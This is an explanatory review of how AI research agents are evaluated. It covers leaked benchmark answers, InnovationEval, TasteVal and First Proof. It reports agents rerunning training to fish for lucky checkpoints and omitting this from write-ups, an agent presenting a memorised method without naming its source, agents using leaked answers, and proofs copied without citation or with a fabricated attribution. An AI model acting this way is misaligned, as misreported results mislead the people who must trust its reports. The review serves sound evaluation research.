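Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents with and without access to Hugging Face. With access, the agents found a copy with answers there for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions from the study's three benchmarks by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comparing contaminated with clean questions had shown no benefit from leaks. Rerunning the same questions with the site blocked showed that the most thorough of the three agents had benefited.

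*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to compare the two methods. The team audited five open agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and then closed the leaks. The success rates on clean questions and the estimates from removal are calculated from the team's figures.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Affected questions, leaks blocked | Clean questions | Inflation estimated by removal | Inflation found by blocking |
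|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 46.5% | 59.8% | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

Removing the affected questions understates the inflation for three of the agents, because they found those questions harder than the rest. The other two found them easier. The correction can also change a ranking. Agents-A1 fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, dropping it below Glasseeker-9B (61.6%), which Pang and colleagues built themselves.

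Blocking websites can give a wrong estimate of how much online answers raise an agent's score. Pang and colleagues blocked GitHub repositories as well as dataset pages, and some of those may hold legitimate information that the agent needed, which would make the estimate too high. A copy of the answers at an address missing from the blocklist would make it too low. Chance can also affect the estimate when few runs are involved. Apodex-mini's success rate on its affected questions fell from 81.0% to 76.2%, a difference of about two questions.

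A quicker correction is to mark every contaminated answer wrong, but this assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where that assumption was mostly wrong. An improved detector found 11 unintended solutions in a team of agents' BrowseComp run. Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still solved 8 of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. When Anthropic re-ran 11 such questions with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered only 5 correctly, so the leaks had probably helped it more.

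### Why switching off the web is not a simple fix

Banning web access stops these leaks but makes the test less realistic, sometimes much less. On MedXpertQA, Tongyi Deep Research scored 28.5% without search and 40.6% with it. The leaked answers that the detector found can account for less than one of those 12 points, so most of the gain apparently came from ordinary reading.

Test designers differ on whether to let systems search online. First Proof allows it, while InnovationEval, in which a model must rediscover a training method it hasn't seen, forbids it.

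The choice is harder for research tasks than for exam questions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from published papers. The agent is given what the field knew and what remained puzzling, but not what the paper found. Searching the literature is one of the six stages of its work. In the medical exams, a page with the question's context but no answer gave little help. In these research tasks, the source paper contains the answer, so the two kinds of leakage are nearly the same.

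For 70 of the tasks, Fei and colleagues judge whether the agent's process was rigorous and consistent, not whether its conclusion matches the paper's, so an agent gains little by copying only the conclusion. But an agent that found the paper could still copy its method, which is a large part of what makes the process look rigorous.

### What each remedy misses

Block lists are the most common defense. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam covers all of Hugging Face, several study sites, individual papers, one post on X and one discussion on Hacker News. Such specific entries suggest that people add leaks as they find them, so agents can still reach any copy nobody has noticed. Some dataset owners also insert a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers keep the data out of training. Han and colleagues found that people who re-uploaded the tests had sometimes removed the marker.

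Evaluators can instead limit agents to pages from before a certain date, as ResearchGym did. If they rely on a search engine's own date filter, pages that reveal the answer often get through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 41% of the questions, at least one page in the results revealed the outcome. With DuckDuckGo's filter, this happened for 55%.

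One leak came from a 2016 article about North Korean missiles, because a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Technical papers probably change less than news pages, so leaks may be less common in research tasks.

Search rankings can hint at later events even when the pages themselves contain no information about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The search ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East near the top, although the date had no such association before 2023.

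A frozen copy of the web gives every agent the same pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed, curated set of documents, which also makes results repeatable. But someone has to choose the documents. Some BrowseComp questions had become unsolvable because the original pages had vanished, and *UniACE* (2026) used two AI agents to find replacements. A collection built around known questions may be easier to search than the real web, and it leaves out unexpected sources that could change a project's direction. Freezing also doesn't remove leaked answers that were already online when the copy was made.

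Reviewing the logs works with either kind of search. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut, so evaluators have to examine what the agent did. Their examples include agents that found text from hacking competition challenges on blogs. Some research tests already do this kind of review. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), PaperBench uses an automated judge to search the logs for forbidden web addresses, and the judge in PostTrainBench raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

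A transcript review can find these cases only if the log records them and the detector recognizes them. Anthropic had a model read every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam and had people check what it flagged, but a better detector later found three more cases. Many commercial agents disclose only a summary and a list of web addresses. Publishing full logs, as ResearchGym did, would help outsiders review the runs but would expose the test further.

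Logs also can't show what a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching. Such a model may guess the answer first and use the web only to confirm it, and the log will then show only legitimate searches.

If a question has no published answer, evaluators can let the agent use the web without exposing the solution. They have no answer key, so experts must usually judge the result unless a program can check it. The literature may still contain most of the solution, and the experts must know that literature well enough to tell what the agent added.

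## InnovationEval: rediscovering a training method the model has not seen

A published method can still be used to judge an agent's research if the agent can neither remember it nor look it up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built InnovationEval on this principle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method, which meant finding ideas, writing the code, running the experiments, interpreting the results and deciding when to stop. Epoch then compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published in January 2026.

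The main test used two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose training data predated *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced SDPO. They worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one of the chips used to train AI models. In one set of the paper's experiments, each training run took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours, so each model had enough computing time for about 125 runs of that size.

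People still chose the research area, the baseline and the measure of success. The agents did everything else.

### How SDPO works

SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and training makes its better answers more likely. A standard method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

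GRPO advantage = the answer's reward − the average reward of the group.

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training discourages a whole program even if only one character is wrong. If all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

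SDPO makes use of the information that often comes with a failure, such as an error message. The model goes over its failed answer a second time, now with the error message or a correct answer from the same group in view. It doesn't write anything new. It only recalculates how probable each token of the old answer is, and each token gets its own advantage:

SDPO advantage = log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

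In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked a small model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then told it to leave out n. Its original code used "n + 1" as the endpoint, which includes n in Python. With the feedback in its context, the model assigned lower probabilities to only a few tokens of its earlier answer, around the mistake. If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't adjust it.

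Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. Here the model without feedback is trained to match the same model with feedback, so the method is called "self-distillation". It adds little computation because a model can score existing text much faster than it can generate new text.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a well-tuned version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Much of the idea behind SDPO already existed. Earlier researchers had used a stronger model to correct a weaker one's own answers token by token, and many had shown models feedback and asked them to try again. The training data for Sol and Fable 5 therefore probably covered these techniques, but not this way of combining them.

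### A score of 35% or 15%

For each result, Owen and Bye report what share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline the agent achieved. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. If the full improvement were SDPO's 7.6-point lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, 35% would be about 2.7 points.

Sol's method also made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of real time. They also excluded improvements that came from rerunning nearly the same training, which fell outside the task. That left 15%, or about 1.1 points on the same scale. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique achieved no improvement.

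Which of two training methods wins can depend on when someone compares them. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions with SDPO and with GRPO. After one hour SDPO led by 50.6% to 35.1%, but after five hours GRPO led by 59.9% to 56.8%. The order reversed in the same way on the other model they trained. A slow method might also look good when researchers compare training steps and poor when they compare hours, and a company that pays for chips by the hour will usually care about hours.

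Sol may be able to do post-training despite its low score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a brief prompt, and Sol found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the post-training script for a smaller model. PostTrainBench, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), tests a similar ability by giving agents ten hours on one chip to raise a raw model's score on a particular benchmark. Known methods are enough for that task, whereas InnovationEval requires a new one.

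### How lucky reruns inflate a score

When Sol and Fable 5 struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs. Training is partly random, for example in which answers the model generates, so two runs with the same settings end with different scores. An agent that reports only its best run can make a useless method look good.

Suppose the baseline scores 40 on average, SDPO scores 48, and an agent's new method has no effect. The agent trains with it five times and gets scores of 39, 41, 40, 42 and 38. The average is 40, which correctly shows no improvement. If the agent reports only the best score, 42, it appears to have achieved 2/8, or 25%, of SDPO's gain.

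More reruns inflate the score further, though each one adds less than the last. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs | Expected best score | Apparent share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 5 | 41.7 | 22% |
| 10 | 42.3 | 29% |
| 40 | 43.2 | 40% |

At 24 GPU-hours each, ten runs would use only 8% of the budget in InnovationEval.

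Testing the winner on new questions solves only part of this problem. If the model did well because the first set of questions happened to suit it, new questions will show that. But chance in training can also produce a model that really is slightly better and does well on the new questions too. This can happen even if the method is no better than the baseline, which would also have produced a few lucky models if run as often. To judge the method, a researcher has to train several times and average the results, or give the baseline as many tries. Hübotter and colleagues also report the best score each method reached within a time limit, but they apply the same rule to GRPO and SDPO.

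The transcripts show that both agents recognized that reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described the agents' techniques at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. In any case, people had to check every result themselves.

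METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had a related problem with the same model a few months earlier. It tried to measure the length of software tasks Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating.

### Models that had probably seen the paper

Several newer models came out after the task was built but before the final write-up, which created a natural experiment in contamination. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorized its details. Owen and Bye tested two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and separately gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

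| Agent | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| Fable 5 | Given the text | Below SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | The highest score, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Below SDPO, after abandoning an attempt to implement it |

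Astra based its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, so someone who read only the write-up could have taken the method for an independent discovery. But the logs show that Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that memory explains most of Astra's score.

The newer models' training data may have included work that came after the original paper. By April 2026, other researchers had published *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), which describes a method that trains on successful answers with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO. A model that reproduced such a follow-up from its training data could in principle beat the original method without producing anything new.

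Comparing Astra with Sol does not show how much the leak helped, because Astra is also a newer and generally stronger model. The two Fable 5 conditions make a better comparison because they use the same model and differ mainly in whether it had the paper.

None of the agents that knew the method matched its published score, so not knowing the idea can't have been the only obstacle. ResearchGym had found the same pattern when it gave GPT-5 a short description of each withheld method. InnovationEval repeats the result with much stronger models, one of which had the whole paper.

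This is a little surprising, because the AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than finding ideas. InnovationEval suggests that carrying out an idea takes more than writing code, but it doesn't refute the researchers' view, since the agents that had to find their own idea also did badly.

Fable 5.1, for example, started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. A negative result may mean that the idea is wrong, or it may come from a bug or poor settings, and a researcher has to work out which. Hübotter and colleagues report that two changes made SDPO much more stable: letting the teacher change more slowly than the student, and using a different measure of how far the two disagree. An agent that implemented only the basic formula could see training go wrong and blame the idea.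 That might be what happened to Fable 5.1, but this is only a guess. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied completed all their engineering but also made little progress on the research questions.

### How far one task can take the argument

The case that execution was weak rests on three results. If each agent that had the paper made one attempt and had a 50% chance of matching SDPO, all three would still fail one time in eight. By the usual statistical standard, three failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 63%. The case also holds only if a competent human team with the paper and the same budget would reach the published score, which is not always true of machine-learning papers.

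Sol's share of the gain is uncertain for a similar reason. In the example above, scores vary by 1.5 points and SDPO's gain is 8 points. If someone averaged three runs of the agent's method and three of the baseline, the standard error of the agent's share would be about 15 percentage points. A measured share of 15% would then be compatible with no improvement or with a true share of 30%. The real noise could be larger or smaller than in this example.

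SDPO is also only one method, and another paper from the same month might have contained an idea that agents find easily, or one that none would ever reach. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year ago would have. They plan to repeat the test with other innovations. Until then, InnovationEval is good evidence that these agents failed to invent something as good as SDPO, but much weaker evidence of how often agents would fail across machine learning.

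### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test from the same month, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It leaves out the choice of problem and measures the other two abilities on eight tasks, which include selecting training data, modeling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

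TasteVal separates these abilities from programming skill by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, implements it, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is a person or a model. The Researcher has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of real time, and decides after each report what to try next. It can use the internet, but Jaffe and Sherburn created the tasks from scratch and keep them private, so it shouldn't find solutions there.

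The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading in the field, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then asked how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

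compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours.

If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. When the model ends with the lower score, InnovationEval compares the times at that score instead. It also uses two older models as intermediate points of comparison, because a direct comparison with the expert is not very informative for systems far from the human level.

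Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no more efficient than the best experts.

The comparison favors the humans more than it seems to, because it sets the models' average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. This again selects for lucky attempts, but by the humans rather than the models.

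A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's results were 2.3 times as good. Models now reach a good solution much sooner, but their solutions have improved more gradually. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

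### Why both results can hold

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs in TasteVal by itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when it worked through the Coder, so programming was not what limited it on these tasks. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the Coder takes over the work that defeated the agents in InnovationEval. That explanation could still be partly right, because a new reinforcement-learning algorithm may be harder to implement than anything in TasteVal.

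Better models don't fully explain the difference either. Owen and Bye don't describe Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.1 took both tests. It roughly equaled the best experts in one and did worse than a single published paper in the other, even though it had probably read that paper.

What the two tests count as success seems to matter more. In TasteVal, a Researcher can use any permitted method that raises the score, including standard ones. To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' official submissions. It put none of them in the category "Invented", which requires at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature. Among runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5, most submissions combined known components. The experts worked in much the same way:

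| Class | What it means | Experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known components | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a known component | 8% |
| Invented | Adds a component not in the literature | 0% |

So neither Opus 5.5 nor the people it beat were inventing anything. SDPO would probably count as at least "Modified", since it takes an existing form of distillation and replaces the stronger teacher with the model itself. For each model before Sol, at most one of the 30 submissions examined was "Modified".

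The human standards also differ. TasteVal's experts were individuals working on an assigned problem with 40 hours of chip time. SDPO came from a team of eleven, and Epoch could choose it as a target only because the project had worked. Nobody knows how often a human team would produce something as good if told to invent a better post-training method with 3,000 GPU-hours. If most would fail, an agent could be faster than a strong expert at ordinary experiments and still score 15% on InnovationEval.

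Noise also causes more trouble in InnovationEval than in TasteVal. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Fable 5 did repeat its training in InnovationEval, but to find a high score rather than to measure the variation. This weakness probably lowers a model's score less in TasteVal, which scores the finished submission. A slightly better model from a lucky training run counts in full there if it also does well on hidden test data. InnovationEval is meant to assess the technique, so any part of the score that comes from a lucky training run is an error.

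TasteVal also gives the Researcher a clear measure of progress that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and many research problems have no such measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see the measure.

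Agents can do very well without human ideas when there is a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small models. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and the scores came from public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

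Choosing research questions, the part of research taste that TasteVal leaves out, may be harder for models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to choose better questions.

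## First Proof: solved but unpublished mathematics problems

InnovationEval kept its answer from the agents by choosing a paper newer than their training data and blocking internet access. First Proof, a project of university mathematicians, allows internet access. Its questions came up in mathematicians' own research, and those mathematicians have solved them but never posted the solutions.

Many of these questions are lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. A lemma's proof may sit in a draft for months before its author publishes it. Until then, the lemma makes a good test question, because an expert knows the proof and no model can have read it. But Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year. The project ran rounds of ten problems each in February, June and October 2026.

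### The February questions and the risk of a leak

The eleven mathematicians who set the first round spent a few weeks trying about 20 candidate questions on the best public models from Google and OpenAI, and kept ten. They kept a question only if a model could restate it correctly from a one-page description and its author agreed to release a proof of about five pages or less. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the ten questions as a sample from the "true distribution" of questions that mathematicians work on. This overstates how representative the questions are, since they left out anything with a long proof.

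First Proof published its questions with encrypted answers on February 5 and released the decrypted answers on February 13. Encryption kept the answers hidden until then and made it possible to show afterwards that they had existed from the start.

Just before publication, the organisers gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with no follow-up conversation. One of the two prompts they used discouraged web search, to see what the models could do without it. Both prompts revealed that the question had an answer.

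These trials risked a leak because they sent unpublished questions to two of the companies most likely to attempt them. Both companies normally kept such chats for no more than a month. But by the organisers' reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat for longer once it had removed the user's identity, and Google could keep for up to three years any chat that its human reviewers had read. The chats contained the questions and the models' attempts, but not the human proofs. A company could probably have gained a few weeks' head start at most. That is much less serious than a leaked proof, but outsiders can't rule out that it happened.

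### Partial answers that were already online

The organisers' statement that the answers had never appeared on the internet was not quite true of question 1, which concerns a probability measure used in quantum field theory. Martin Hairer, who contributed the question, had already posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof, so its answer failed.

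The public models answered only questions 9 and 10 correctly in these trials, and closely related work had already been published on both. Question 9, by Joe Kileel, is a variant of a theorem he published with two colleagues in 2024. Kileel notes that a model that found and understood the paper would have a "warm-start". But the best answer came from the prompt that discouraged web search, and its proof differed from Kileel's, so the model may have relied little on the paper.

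Question 10 asks for a faster way to do a calculation on data tables with missing entries. The model's method was faster than that of Tamara Kolda, who set the question. She then searched and found the method's main idea in a 2016 paper, which the model had not cited. Kolda had not known about that idea. Even if the author of a question keeps her own solution private, she can't be sure that nobody else has published the key step.

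### Google's and OpenAI's entries

Anyone could attempt the questions during the week before the answers came out. First Proof's rules did not allow human mathematical input. Google and OpenAI entered unreleased models and reported very different amounts of human help.

Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) state in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating Google's solutions. They pasted the questions unchanged into two versions of the Aletheia agent. A Gemini model, given a fixed prompt, then checked each proof and wrote it up. Both versions gave no solution to the same four problems because they reported failure, ran out of time or, in one case, failed this check. Google's team designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because experts have little time to check them.

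After the solutions were finished, Google's experts chose a preferred solution for each problem from the two versions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a choice can give a "potentially huge performance advantage". In this case it raised the score by one or two problems.

Problem 8, one of the six, is doubtful. Five of the seven experts Google consulted accepted the proof. The experts mostly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much detail a proof needs before it is "publishable after minor revisions". The weakest step was joining the smooth pieces at a surface's corners to each other along its edges. The public models had gone wrong at the same stage in the organisers' trials.

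OpenAI used a model that was still in training, so its entry combines the work of several versions. The model solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6 as training continued, and problem 4 two days later. OpenAI describes "limited human supervision" in which staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry. Scientific American describes the effort as a week-long sprint with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. When people tell a model which strategy is worth retrying, it doesn't have to judge that itself, and such judgment can be a large part of the work in mathematics.

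OpenAI at first thought that six of its ten solutions were probably correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later judged one of them wrong and put the total at five or more. OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear transcripts, The Stack reports. They later developed a method that they said would give similar results without human help, but they had tried it on only one proof.

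| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, by the company's count | 6 | At least 5 |
| Reported human input | Choice between two finished solutions | Suggested retries and expert feedback |
| Record of the work | Prompts and outputs published | No clear transcripts |
| Model available to outsiders | No | No |

Google's account is easier to check. Its team emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which shows that they did not come from the official answers, and anyone can read the published proofs. But outsiders could not run Aletheia to see whether it would produce such proofs by itself, so they have to trust Google on that. They have to trust OpenAI on the same point, and without transcripts even OpenAI's own staff would find it hard to say how much their suggestions had contributed.

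Outsiders also struggled to tell which proofs were correct. There was no formal grading, only an online forum, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had together solved "maybe eight" problems and produced thousands of pages of garbage. Google's six solutions and OpenAI's solutions to problems 4 and 6 also add up to eight.

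### June: the organisers run the tests

For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every test themselves. They accepted only systems that used models publicly available by May 28, and each team had to submit its code. The organisers started each system on a fresh cloud computer, gave it the ten problems and stopped it after 24 hours. The systems could fetch papers from the web, but nobody could send them hints.

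Contributors also had to follow stricter rules. They could not work for AI companies while they took part, and each wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Another expert checked each human solution. The models the organisers tried, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, failed on all ten final problems, so the set is probably harder for AI than an ordinary collection of lemmas.

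Thirty referees graded the solutions. Each solution went to two or three experts in the field, with a random animal name in place of the system's name. They gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Only the first two counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

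| System | Developer | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on an equation with random noise, differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. ProofCouncil's pass on problem 3 is less clear-cut. The problem was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The human solution covers only probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, while ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values.

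None of the four systems solved problems 4, 8 or 10. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem. On problem 10, two systems had a workable strategy but left out central steps. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's version.

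The time that people had needed was a poor guide to what the systems could solve.

| Problem | Time the contributors reported | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random equations) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 that gave an answer |

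Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, though not necessarily harder, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage. The results for problem 2 support that explanation.

### Problem 2: contamination, scholarship or plagiarism?

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands. To make one, you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends. Schwartz proved that this can be done smoothly, without the paper passing through itself, only if the strip's length is more than √3, or about 1.73, times its width. He had worked on the question on and off for about four years.

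For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with one made of flat triangles. The edge of each triangle along the side of the strip shrinks, while the other two stretch. The systems had to prove that √3 is still the limit. The published theorem is about real paper, which bends without stretching, so it doesn't apply directly. Schwartz wrote in advance that a system would have to find its own proof or recognize that his article was relevant, understand it and translate the argument. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the article could do this fairly quickly.

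Three systems translated the argument. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places without citing it. The UCLA system cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, an omission one reviewer called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background to a different part of the proof. Momus applied the published theorem to triangles it doesn't cover, and the referees rejected its solution.

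If the test is meant to show whether a system can invent a proof like Schwartz's, this is contamination. His paper provides most of the argument, whether a system learned it in training or downloaded it during the test. But adapting a known proof to a new setting is also ordinary mathematical work, and Momus's failure shows that the adaptation took some understanding. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Terence Tao's view that contamination by earlier literature is a matter of degree. At one extreme a model reproduces a known solution, and towards the other it recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. The first half of ProofCouncil's proof is close to reproduction, but the second half used a construction from six triangles that surprised the reviewers, so it is stronger evidence of independent work.

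Plagiarism is a separate matter because it concerns credit. A mathematician may use Schwartz's argument but has to attribute it to Schwartz. By that standard, the reviewers' complaint is justified. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper immediately if a person had submitted it.

The missing citations also make the test harder to interpret. A referee who had never read Schwartz's paper might have credited the systems with a brilliant idea. On problem 1, reviewers noticed that two solutions resembled published work by Dan Turetsky, but could not tell whether the systems had drawn on it.

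### What ten problems can show

Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But it had only ten problems. If these were a random sample, ProofCouncil's score of 6 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Comparisons between systems are also weak. ProofCouncil is built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so comparing it with the plain model should show what the harness adds. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, of the nine problems both attempted, ProofCouncil solved 6 and the plain model solved 4. The difference comes from two problems, and even if the harness had no effect, two such differences would both favor the same system half the time.

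Software faults also affected the scores. ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. The plain model solved it, so the organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Howlett (2026) therefore reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got "six or seven" right. The Princeton team reported that faults had corrupted some of Momus's runs.

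First Proof tests only the proof of a finished statement, which can leave out the novel part of the research. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed problem 7, wrote that the novelty lay in defining a new geometric object and that its properties were fairly easy to work out afterwards. The question included the definition, and all four systems solved the problem. Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10 also stated what to prove. Others did not say which answer was correct, and Momus lost time on problems 1 and 8 trying to prove the wrong one.

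The rule that systems must use public models also has a drawback. It excluded Aletheia, although unreleased models had done much better than public ones in February. The June results therefore show what a mathematician could pay to use at the time, and the leading companies may have had much better models. Allowing unreleased models would probably have brought back the secrecy that spoiled the first round, unless the companies let outsiders run them.

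Finally, the organisers can use each problem only once, so each round of ten problems needs about 30 referees and new problems from working mathematicians.

### Newer models in October

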